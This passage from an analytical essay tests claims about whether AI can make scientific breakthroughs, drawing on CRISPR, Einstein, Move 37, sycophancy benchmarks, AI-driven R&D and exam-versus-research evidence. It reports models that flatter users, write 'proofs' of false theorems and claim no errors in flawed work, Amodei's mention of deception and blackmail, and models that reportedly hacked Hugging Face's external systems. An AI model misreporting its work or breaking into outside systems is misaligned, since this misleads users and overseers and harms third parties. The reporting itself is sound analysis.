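Wolf is more interested in new questions and rejected assumptions, but he also complains that models had not connected previously unrelated facts. He apparently counts such a connection as real knowledge, even if it isn't revolutionary.

### How biologists discovered CRISPR

Both essays use CRISPR as an example, which makes it a good test of how much originality an ordinary breakthrough needs. Biologists have known about the DNA since the 1980s, but nobody knew what it did until the 2000s. Wolf says that biologists knew about CRISPR's role in bacterial immunity in the 1980s and then took 25 years to think of another use for it. Amodei's essay gives the same impression, though he may mean only that the DNA was known by then.

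In *Nucleotide sequence of the iap gene, responsible for alkaline phosphatase isozyme conversion*, Ishino, Shinagawa and colleagues (1987) reported a short stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals, next to a gene they were studying in the bacterium *E. coli*. Nakata, Amemura and Makino (1989) described it more fully in *Unusual nucleotide arrangement with repeated sequences in the Escherichia coli K-12 chromosome*. A sequence of 29 DNA letters occurred 14 times in one place, with 32 or 33 letters between the copies, and a similar one occurred seven times further along. They found matching DNA in *Salmonella* too, but didn't know what it was for.

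In *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), the geneticist Eric Lander described in detail what happened next and named about a dozen scientists who shared in the discovery. His judgments about credit call for some caution. Vence, in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed*, pointed out that the Broad Institute, which Lander ran, was then fighting over the patents, and that the article did not disclose this. MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist’s Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) also warned that readers might find it partial to one side. The dates, however, are those of published papers, so anyone can check them.

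In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe from the nearby marshes. When he learned that the distantly related *E. coli* had them too, he reasoned that they must do something important, and spent about a decade trying to find out what. Biologists suggested gene regulation, DNA repair and other functions, but all of these guesses were wrong, as was Mojica's own guess that the repeats help distribute DNA when a cell divides.

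He found the answer in August 2003. Other pieces of DNA, called spacers, lie between the repeats and differ from one another. Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with databases of known DNA, and 88 resembled sequences in the databases. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*, a later review, reports that 47 of these matched viruses, 10 matched plasmids (small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria) and 31 matched chromosomal DNA. One spacer came from a virus to which the bacterium carrying it was resistant. Mojica concluded that the spacers work as an immune memory of past infections. He had found nothing when he tried the same search before, but the databases had grown since then.

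Four journals rejected his paper, one of them because it lacked sufficient "novelty and importance", before it appeared in February 2005. Two French groups published much the same idea that year. In 2007 Philippe Horvath, Rodolphe Barrangou and their colleagues confirmed the idea in bacteria used to make yogurt. They exposed the bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their spacers.

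After that, the idea of gene editing came quickly. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR attacks DNA and predicted that it could be useful for destroying chosen DNA sequences outside bacteria. They applied for a patent covering editing but abandoned the application because they had too little experimental evidence. In 2012 two groups, one led by Virginijus Siksnys and the other by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, showed in test tubes that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. In January 2013 two more groups reported using it to edit human cells.

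*CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* credits Doudna and Charpentier's paper with proposing CRISPR gene editing, rather than dating the idea to 2008. Lander's institute stood to gain if Doudna's contribution looked smaller, but he quotes the 2008 prediction word for word, and it is hard to read as anything other than a proposal for gene editing.

These dates weaken Amodei's account of the delay. Most of the 25 years passed before anyone had published the immune function, and nobody could have thought of repurposing a bacterial immune system before knowing it was one. Part of that wait was for the matching viral DNA to be added to the databases. After Mojica's paper, only three years passed before gene editing was predicted.

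The history still gives Amodei some support, for a reason he doesn't mention. Very few people were working on the repeats, and Mojica's decisive search took him about a week at a computer. Millions of AI copies could run a similar search for every unexplained piece of DNA, and run it again whenever the databases grew.

Wolf's version is less accurate. He presents CRISPR gene editing as the result of somebody asking whether a familiar thing could do an entirely different job. But by 2012 gene editing was already an established goal. Biologists had known since the 1990s that cutting both strands of DNA at a chosen point makes it much easier to change a gene there. They had already built two kinds of tool for this, zinc-finger nucleases and TALEs, but both required a new protein for each target. CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA, which is far easier to make. Developing it took a brilliant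 connection between known facts, then many experiments to make it work, but nobody had to reject an accepted belief about what CRISPR was.

The most original step came about twenty years earlier, when Mojica decided that the repeats were worth a decade of his career. His question wasn't entirely new, because the Japanese group had noted that the function of the repeats was unknown, but Mojica judged that it mattered. That judgment is close to the taste that Wolf finds missing in models, so CRISPR does support him, but at the start of the research rather than at the end, where he puts it.

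### Whether Einstein answered other people's questions

Special relativity is a better example for Wolf, but it too began with a problem that others had posed. Physicists in the 19th century thought of light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, and expected the earth's motion through it to have a small effect on light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect and couldn't find it. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction they travel. By 1904 he had essentially arrived at the equations that convert the position x and time t of an event for one observer into x′ and t′ for another, who moves past at speed v:

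x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Einstein derived the same equations in 1905. Lorentz had treated t′ as a mathematical convenience and still believed in one true time, whereas Einstein took t′ to be the time that the moving observer's clocks show. If two lamps 300,000 kilometres apart flash simultaneously for one observer, the flashes come about 0.58 seconds apart for another who travels from one lamp towards the other at half the speed of light. In Einstein's view, neither observer is mistaken.

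Einstein began from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady velocity and that the speed of light doesn't depend on the motion of its source. Wolf admires the courage it took to begin from an axiom that defied common sense, but each principle was fairly respectable on its own. Galileo had used a version of the first, and physicists would expect the second of any wave. The two seemed to contradict each other, but Einstein saw that they do so only if time is the same for everyone. He had also read a book by Henri Poincaré, who wrote that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are simultaneous.

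Einstein gave a new answer to an existing question by rejecting an assumption that hardly anyone had noticed making. This weakens Wolf's contrast between people who answer questions and people who challenge what they have learned. A model that works hard enough on a well-posed problem might also reject an assumption if nothing else fits. But an examiner who marked only the final equations would have given Lorentz and Einstein about the same grade, which supports Wolf's view.

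Einstein's other famous work of that year also dealt largely with known puzzles. He explained the jittering of tiny particles in water, which Robert Brown had described in the 1820s. He also explained Philipp Lenard's 1902 finding that brighter light doesn't give more energy to the electrons it knocks out of metal. To do so, he proposed that light comes in separate packets, which contradicted the wave theory that nearly every physicist accepted. In a letter to a friend, he called his paper on light very revolutionary, but not the one on relativity.

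Copernicus also built on some of what he had read. He cited ancient authors who thought the earth moved, and he wanted to fix a feature of Ptolemy's astronomy that had bothered astronomers for centuries. His predictions were not much more accurate than Ptolemy's, so a test of accuracy in 1543 would hardly have distinguished the two systems.

### Move 37 and the invention of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. The program then played against versions of itself, and training made the choices that led to wins more likely. During a match, AlphaGo searched possible continuations, using one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning.

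In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that players generally thought gave away too much territory. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. It won the game, and the match four games to one.

By the four grades, Wolf is right to call AlphaGo's move a good student's answer, because the rules of Go had already defined the problem. But the move also went directly against AlphaGo's human training data. The program had learned that people almost never play there, but it made the move because its later training had rewarded it for winning rather than for resembling people. Professionals have since taken up several openings that they used to consider bad. This suggests that a model can depart from accepted opinion without being an Einstein, provided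 that its score doesn't depend on that opinion. In Go the score comes at the end of the game, whereas it might take many years to score a new theory of Alzheimer's disease.

Wolf's higher standard is inventing Go, which stands for asking truly original questions in science (Fortune, 2025). This is an unfair standard for an individual genius, because Go is more than 2,000 years old and took shape gradually, as far as anyone knows. Einstein didn't invent physics either. He accepted the existing rules, that a theory must be consistent and must agree with experiment, and his achievement was more like finding an astonishing move in Go than inventing the game. Wolf partly concedes the point when he writes that mathematics is a better comparison, since games are human constructs.

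Computers can also invent games. In 2007 the researcher Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented Yavalath, in which a player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher later put it on sale. Ludi mixed and altered the rules of existing games, played the results against itself, and scored them on qualities that people tend to enjoy, such as uncertainty about who will win. Yavalath doesn't meet Wolf's standard, because he asks for something more compelling than existing games and it isn't the equal of Go.

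But once Browne had written down what makes a game good, inventing one became a problem with a defined goal. The same could happen with asking good scientific questions if somebody found a reliable way to score them. That looks much harder, because players can tell within an evening whether they enjoy a new game, but biologists needed about twenty years to find out how good Mojica's question was.

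## Three things "compliant" can mean in a language model

Wolf thinks models don't ask good scientific questions because developers have been building "overly compliant helpers". That phrase, like "yes-men", can describe at least three behaviors. A model may agree with its user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. It may stick to claims in its training texts when the evidence it is given contradicts them, which might be called deference to consensus. Or it may work only on tasks someone else has set.

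A model can have one of these habits without the others, and sycophancy and deference can lead to opposite answers. If a user insists that heavy objects fall more slowly than light ones, a sycophantic model agrees and a deferential one disagrees, whether or not the user has measured it.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy comes mostly from the stage of training in which people score answers. In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score s, so that the raters' chance of preferring answer A to answer B is

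1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score it about 0.41 points higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Training then pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. With the standard penalty, the ideal compromise gives each answer a new probability proportional to

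(old probability) × e^(s/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor in favour of agreement is about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time will now agree more than 98% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the model.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had probably made the problem worse.

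In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured sycophancy in mathematics, where it is fairly clear who is right. They took more than 600 problems from that year's high-school competitions and had a model rewrite them as plausible but false theorems. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and discarded the failures, leaving 504. One original problem asked for all functions f on very large whole numbers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). Only the function that is zero everywhere works, but the false version asked for a proof that another one exists.

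They gave the false theorems to ten models and counted an answer as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and wrote a proof. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic answers, at 29%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. Another model classified the answers and agreed with human judgments 95% of the time.

These figures probably mix sycophancy with plain inability. A model that can't solve the original problem may not notice that the altered one is false, and a student asked to prove something in an exam will also assume it is true. Petrov and colleagues partly separated the two by checking which original problems each model could solve. On proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original and 21.5% when it could. The lower figure is the better estimate of sycophancy because the model had shown it could do the mathematics.

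More capable models were generally less sycophantic, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate of sycophancy despite solving the third-largest share of the original problems. Telling it to check each problem before starting cut that rate by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the gain from this kind of instruction came from answers in which the model solved the correct problem without pointing out the mistake. Extra training on about 13,000 examples helped a small model much less, lowering its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

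A powerful AI working alone for weeks would mostly have no user to flatter, but it might still agree too readily with its own ideas. Petrov and colleagues tested this by editing conversations so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own suggestion, and sycophancy rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. They also had two models each choose the best of four answers they had written, and the models often picked a sycophantic answer over a truthful one.

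In mathematics, developers can avoid much of this by having a model write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A proof of a false theorem will fail the check, even if the model is sycophantic. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a collection of tests called MathArena, includes Lean proofs of research-level statements and a harder test similar to BrokenMath. That test takes claims from the abstracts of new papers, makes them false and asks models to prove them. Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so a sycophantic model could mislead them for much longer.

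Amodei evidently regards sycophancy as a fault in training, which is more or less Wolf's view too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists it with laziness, deception and blackmail among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown, and he takes these as a sign that training is hard to control. Anthropic also gave sycophancy its own section in the 2025 system card for Claude 4, which reports the company's safety tests on that model.

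### Deference to the textbooks

Deference to consensus starts earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Newton's laws appear in many textbooks and exam solutions, so a model that predicts these texts well will assign Newton's laws a high probability nearly everywhere.

A model should usually trust an accepted law over a measurement that contradicts it, because a surprising measurement is more often a mistake than a discovery. Suppose an accepted law has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in some new situation, and experiments wrongly contradict a true law 1% of the time. One contradictory result raises the chance that the law fails to about 9%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 91%. A good scientist would doubt the first result but believe the second, so deference becomes a fault only when a model keeps ignoring evidence as it builds up.

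Some models do ignore it. *QuantiPhy* (2025) tests models that can interpret video. In one example, the testers asked for the acceleration of a ball that didn't move as it would under normal gravity, and the model assumed normal gravity anyway. One example doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

Written evidence often persuades models too easily. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models documents in which they had altered facts such as drug doses. The models replaced correct answers with the documents' wrong ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was wildly implausible, but Wolf would want models to consider strange claims.

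In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) examined whether models can reason with physics that contradicts their training. He described three imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so objects stop as soon as nothing pushes them. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas. A model had to work out the rules from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations.

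The models passed all these stages in 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. These counts understate how often the models followed the evidence, because failing one stage failed the whole run. A model with a 74% chance of passing each of three independent stages would pass all three about 40% of the time.

In Decay World, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to ordinary physics. The equivalent mistake in the first world would be to say that pushing a cart from rest for twice as long makes it go four times as far, as Newton's laws imply, when in that world it would go only twice as far. The models seem to have accepted the strange rules in general terms but returned to the familiar ones when they had to calculate. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained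 an error, the model reviewed its work and reported none. However, fifteen runs per world is a small sample, and Zhang relied largely on other models as judges, whose reliability varied from world to world.

Zhang asked the models to find the rules, but Yang, Wang and colleagues didn't tell theirs that there was anything to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), they put 12 models, one at a time, in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. The models could push, throw and carry things, and build their own instruments. One version of the room followed ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law. In one, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together. A model's report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with the model's own experiments.

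GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, apparently 7 out of 42. The other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the law as often as Astra made discoveries, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so there could be some bias in Astra's favour.

Few of the failures Yang and colleagues describe look like models sticking to Newton's laws. Some models noticed something odd but carried on with their plans, while others worked out part of the law but not the conditions under which it applied. The opposite problem appeared in the room with ordinary physics, where the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming altered laws that didn't exist or for giving explanations without enough evidence. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest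 of the floor because a ball went further on it, although the ball had already been moving before each push.

A developer who wanted to reduce deference could train models in artificial worlds like these, where a model can be rewarded automatically for finding the hidden law. But training that rewarded only doubt would probably produce more claims like the one about the grey tile, so the training would also have to include plenty of worlds in which the textbooks are right.

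### Work on tasks that other people set

Yang and colleagues also tried telling Astra to look for a law, warning it that the physics might be altered, and giving it a clue about the particular room. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, and it needed fewer turns. Because they changed three things at once, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from having a question to answer. But even with all this help, Astra failed more than 70% of the time, so finding the question can't have been the only difficulty.

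Astra sometimes found a question unaided. In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switched the force off for a short time. Astra noticed the red ball start to move while it was holding a blue one, put off the collision test it had planned, and kept measuring the delay until it understood the rule. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing and went ahead with its plan. But even Astra tended to stop early. When Yang and colleagues let it take 500 turns instead of 100, it still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions left open.

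Models get little practice at choosing problems. In reinforcement learning, developers supply the task and a way to score the result, so a model usually gains nothing by thinking of a better task. Customers mostly want help with their own problems, and an AI system that pursues goals it chose itself is a safety risk.

AI companies now use models heavily in their own research and have published some figures on who decides what. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. But the company wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and also judge which ideas and results to pursue.

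OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the company measured output in tokens (pieces of text). A scientist can state an excellent research problem in one sentence, while the code to investigate it may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This shows the agents needed steering, though some of the interventions may not have concerned the project's purpose.

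Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are easy to misread because "leads", on Anthropic's scale, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, which Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes as Claude doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. Claude would identify the problem itself only at the highest level, which none of the work Anthropic measured has reached. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

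Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour in engineering, where humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Between the two are many smaller choices about what to try next. According to gentic.news, which summarizes AI news, Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human had 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The same summary says people are still better at choosing which problems matter. These are Anthropic's own measurements, reported second-hand, but if they are roughly right, at least one part of research taste improved quickly in models trained in much the usual way.

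Who sets the priorities depends on permission as well as ability. OpenAI wants its future automated researcher to work under human supervision, so people might keep choosing the problems even if a model could choose better ones. People can also ask a model to choose the problem. A biologist could ask it to list every unexplained feature of a genome and pick the one that deserves ten years of work. A perfectly compliant model would do so, though it might take years to find out whether it had chosen well.

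### Whether predicting the likeliest word rules out unlikely truths

Wolf contrasts models, which predict the most likely next word, with scientists, who look for unlikely truths. That contrast would apply even to a model with none of these habits. He told Fortune much the same about art, where people want the most interesting work rather than the most likely. The replies about context and reinforcement learning are correct, but neither fully answers his argument.

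A model writes a theory piece by piece, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything before it. If an argument has 100 steps, and each has a 90% probability given the ones before, the whole argument has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A model can therefore take a series of likely steps to a conclusion that would have looked very unlikely at the start.

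Wolf could answer that a revolutionary argument contains at least one step that is unlikely even in context. The lapses in Zhang's imaginary worlds support this, because models sometimes used familiar physics there even though the context contradicted it. But models don't have to choose the likeliest continuation every time. Developers usually have them pick at random according to the probabilities, so a step with a 1% chance will turn up about once in a hundred attempts. A person or an automatic check then has to identify it as a good step.

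Reinforcement learning can make such a step much more common. Suppose an answer starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under the formula for training with a penalty, it becomes more likely than all the others combined once its score is about 9.2β higher than theirs, since ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. If β is 0.1, a lead of less than one point is enough. A human player had about the same 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing Move 37, so a starting probability that low doesn't necessarily rule out such a step.

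Under the same formula, however, an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. In practice, a tiny probability is nearly as bad, because training can reward only the answers that a model writes. If the right idea has a one-in-a-billion chance, the model will almost certainly never write it during training, and so will never be rewarded for it.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of what a model produces. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes some answers more likely, it makes others less likely, including good ones that the model hasn't tried. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for this effect by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical, programming and visual problems. They let each model attempt every problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.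 The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with hundreds, which means the original models could still solve some problems that the trained ones no longer could.

For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate on a first attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

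How much this matters for science depends on how many attempts are practical. In biology, running 256 rounds of experiments is impractical, so a model that is right more often on the first try is probably worth the loss of range. The lost range matters more in mathematics, where many attempts are practical.

The narrowing isn't inevitable either. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer reinforcement learning enabled a small model to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Wolf's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a model that predicts words to have trouble with ideas so unlikely that it never tries them in training, but it doesn't show that unlikely truths in general are out of reach. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs begin with an idea the model would never try.

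### Obedience and originality

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, whose motives might range from "completely pliant and obedient" to strange and alien. He worries that terrorists or a dictator could use the pliant ones as mercenaries. The passage also assumes that someone can be both obedient and a genius, which seems right, because a person can serve someone else's goals and still have original ideas about how to achieve them.

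An assigned task can lead to what is, by Wolf's standards, a revolution, as it did for Johannes Kepler. In 1600 Tycho Brahe, whom Kepler had come to assist, gave him the orbit of Mars to work on. The work led Kepler to reject the belief, about two thousand years old, that the planets move in circles or combinations of circles.

Disobedience doesn't guarantee originality, either. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Wolf's company, Hugging Face. Those models were disobedient, but breaking into a computer isn't the kind of doubt Wolf was asking for.

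Wolf can still argue that the two conflict in practice, if training a model to please people also teaches it not to question them. BrokenMath gives this argument some support. But a mathematician who asks for a proof of a false theorem would nearly always prefer to hear that it is false, so a sycophantic model serves its user badly. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to get rid of sycophancy, but much less reason to let a model choose which problems to work on.

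## Whether exams measure the ability to do original research

Wolf criticizes how developers train models because he believes a genius is more than a very good student. Near the end of his essay, he asks for "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". If he is right, models could go from passing school exams to passing the hardest exams anyone can write without getting any closer to a breakthrough.

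Hardly anyone would deny that some people excel in exams and then struggle in research, as Wolf says he did. A stronger claim is that exams measure something unrelated to research ability. An even stronger one is that being good at school hinders research, as Wolf suspects it did for him. Most of the evidence about people fits Wolf's own story but neither of the stronger claims.

### Einstein, Edison and McClintock

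Einstein did fail the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, now called ETH, in 1895. But he was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and he did very well in mathematics and physics but poorly in the general part, which covered subjects such as French and chemistry. He spent the next year at a Swiss school, left with top marks in algebra, geometry and physics, and entered the polytechnic without retaking the exam. His record there supports Wolf's argument better. He skipped many lectures and came fourth of five in his final exams, behind his friend Marcel Grossmann, whose notes he had borrowed. However, when Einstein needed a new kind of geometry for general relativity in 1912, Grossmann, the better student, found it for him.

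The story that a teacher called Edison "addled" comes from Edison, who told it many years later. He was a small boy when it happened and had been at the school for only a few months. His mother took him out and taught him at home.

Barbara McClintock had a doctorate from Cornell by the age of 25, and by 1945 she had joined the National Academy of Sciences and become president of the Genetics Society of America. Colleagues resisted her ideas after that, when she reported that some genetic elements in maize move from one place on a chromosome to another. She is a good example of Wolf's other theme, that experts doubt new ideas, but not of a genius who struggled as a student or did badly in exams.

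### What became of the top scorers

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 gifted young Americans. Most of them took the SAT, a test meant for university applicants, at about 12 or 13. The SAT was hard enough to separate very able children from extraordinary ones, whereas both groups get nearly everything right on an ordinary school test.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* covers 1,586 people in the top 1% of ability, over more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, those with better mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Because the comparison is between people with the same degree, the difference can't be explained simply by high scorers getting into doctoral programmes more often.

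Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that in a group of the study's highest scorers, about one in 10,000 for their age, 44% had doctorates by 38 (a figure that includes medical and law degrees). Together, the group had by then published 392 papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In a separate talent search at Duke University, 37% of the 259 highest scorers earned doctorates, 7.5% became tenured professors and 9% held a patent by the age of 40, according to Medical Xpress (2016). By comparison, 1% of American adults had a patent, according to Vanderbilt University (2006).

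But a patent is a much smaller achievement than overturning astronomy, and most gifted children don't become researchers. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2015) found that 4.1% of two groups from the study had tenure at a major research university.

Mathematics offers a tougher check on Wolf's belief, because he describes his own example of a mathematical breakthrough, a connection between unrelated fields, as the usual basis of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, looked up the later careers of 4,710 people who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try to solve six problems, for up to 42 points. Each extra point went with:

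- a chance of a doctorate in mathematics that was 1 percentage point higher
- 2.6% more publications
- 4.3% more citations
- a chance of a Fields Medal that was 0.03 percentage points higher.

Going by the last number, a ten-point lead was associated with a rise in the chance of winning the medal that exceeded the average contestant's chance, which was only about 0.2%. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win the medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics programmes. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later success.

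The factor of fifty is very uncertain, because 0.2% of 4,710 is only about nine people. The olympiad may also have caused some of the later success. Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020) suggests that it could have increased confidence or given access to better schools. Agarwal and Gaule also concede that research involves forming concepts and hypotheses as well as solving problems, and that olympiad problems already have known solutions, which is close to Wolf's objection. But medallists' lead over other mathematicians was much larger in the highest honours than in the number of papers. If exams measured only the skills of an obedient student, the lead should have been larger in routine work.

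Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, widened the search to olympiads in five subjects, with 37,244 participants, and to 126 major prizes in science and mathematics from 2010 to 2023. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics later won a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university they looked at. But participants in the biology olympiad won no prizes, and those in the chemistry olympiad won only one.

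The biology contest began in 1990, so its participants have had less time to win prizes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the informatics contest began only a year earlier and its participants have won ten. Competition results seem to predict originality best in mathematics, where research is most like a very long exam problem, with little sign that they do so in biology, the main subject of Amodei's forecast.

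These figures also make Wolf's own career less surprising. Even among gold medallists in mathematics, 55 out of 56 have not won a major prize, so it is normal for a superb student to become an ordinary researcher.

### Ordinary grades and later research

Studies of university grades seem to support Wolf more. In 1965, Donald Hoyt reviewed several studies of working scientists for ACT, the organisation behind an American university admissions test. One covered 107 physical scientists at two air force research centres. Their grades had a correlation of 0.27 with how much they wrote and 0.21 with how creative their laboratory chiefs thought they were, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match. Grades had no significant correlation with the originality or quality of their research.

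Another study covered 347 physical scientists and 157 biologists with doctorates who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission. Correlations between their grades in science and experts' ratings of their competence ranged from −0.20 to 0.14, and none was significant. In a third study, eminent psychologists and chemists reported better grades than less creative colleagues of similar age and education. *Do grades and tests predict adult accomplishment?*, a later review of many professions, found generally low positive relationships, which were stronger when a test was closer to the work.

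These correlations are probably too low, because universities and laboratories had already picked the scientists partly for their grades. Suppose the correlation among everyone who applies is r, and selection shrinks the spread of grades (the standard deviation) to a fraction u of what it was. The correlation among those who get in falls to

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.4 and u is 0.5, the result is about 0.21, so half of the apparent connection has disappeared.

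American researchers have had the same argument about the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* cites one analysis of 1,753 people in which grades and GRE scores usefully predicted publications, and another of 683 people in which GRE scores did not predict first-author papers. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that such negative results come from highly selective programmes, where hardly anyone has a low score.

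Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, avoided this problem by studying a programme at Vanderbilt that ignored GRE scores in admissions. Scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile and showed no association with success. But with only 28 students, a correlation had to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed one of 0.2 or 0.3.

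In *Don't judge a scientist by their degree grade*, published in The Biologist, Francis Hooton reported an informal survey of nearly 300 Royal Society fellows in the experimental sciences. Of these, 54% had first-class degrees and 18% had a third or worse, and he concluded that grades are not a reliable sign of research ability. His figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because fewer than one in ten British graduates got a first for most of the 20th century, so firsts were far more common among the fellows than among graduates in general.

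If being good at school got in the way of originality, the relationship between ability and creativity should flatten or reverse near the top. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and found little consistent evidence for it. They cite a correlation of 0.19 between ability and creative achievement in science, mostly from studies in which people reported their own achievements. Ability therefore accounts for under 4% of the differences in creative achievement in these studies, and the taste and courage that Wolf has in mind could explain much of the rest.

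Wai and Brown also report a ranking of universities by scientific prizes per graduate. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris came first and the École Polytechnique sixth. Both choose their students mainly through highly competitive exams.

### Why the same score may mean less in a model

People who do well in exams tend to learn fast, remember well, work hard and care about the subject. These traits also help in research, which is probably why exam scores predict research performance at all. A model can get the same score in other ways. Its training data may include nearly every competition problem ever published, while a school pupil may have seen a few thousand, so a problem that is new to the pupil may closely resemble one the model was trained on. Developers also train models directly on problems with checkable answers, like those in exams.

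People's research output also depends on what happens after the exam. Wai and Brown describe a study in which gifted students who had more opportunities in science before university later earned more doctorates, publications and patents, even after the study partly adjusted for mathematical ability. Agarwal and Gaule found that olympiad contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A high score therefore seems to lead to research mainly when good teaching and a suitable career follow. Developers could give models something similar by training them on long research projects, but nobody can tell from an exam score whether they have.

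The human evidence therefore weakens Wolf's argument more than it supports Amodei's. It gives us reason to doubt that exam ability and originality conflict, but it doesn't show that a model with a gold medallist's score is as likely as a gold medallist to win a Fields Medal.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

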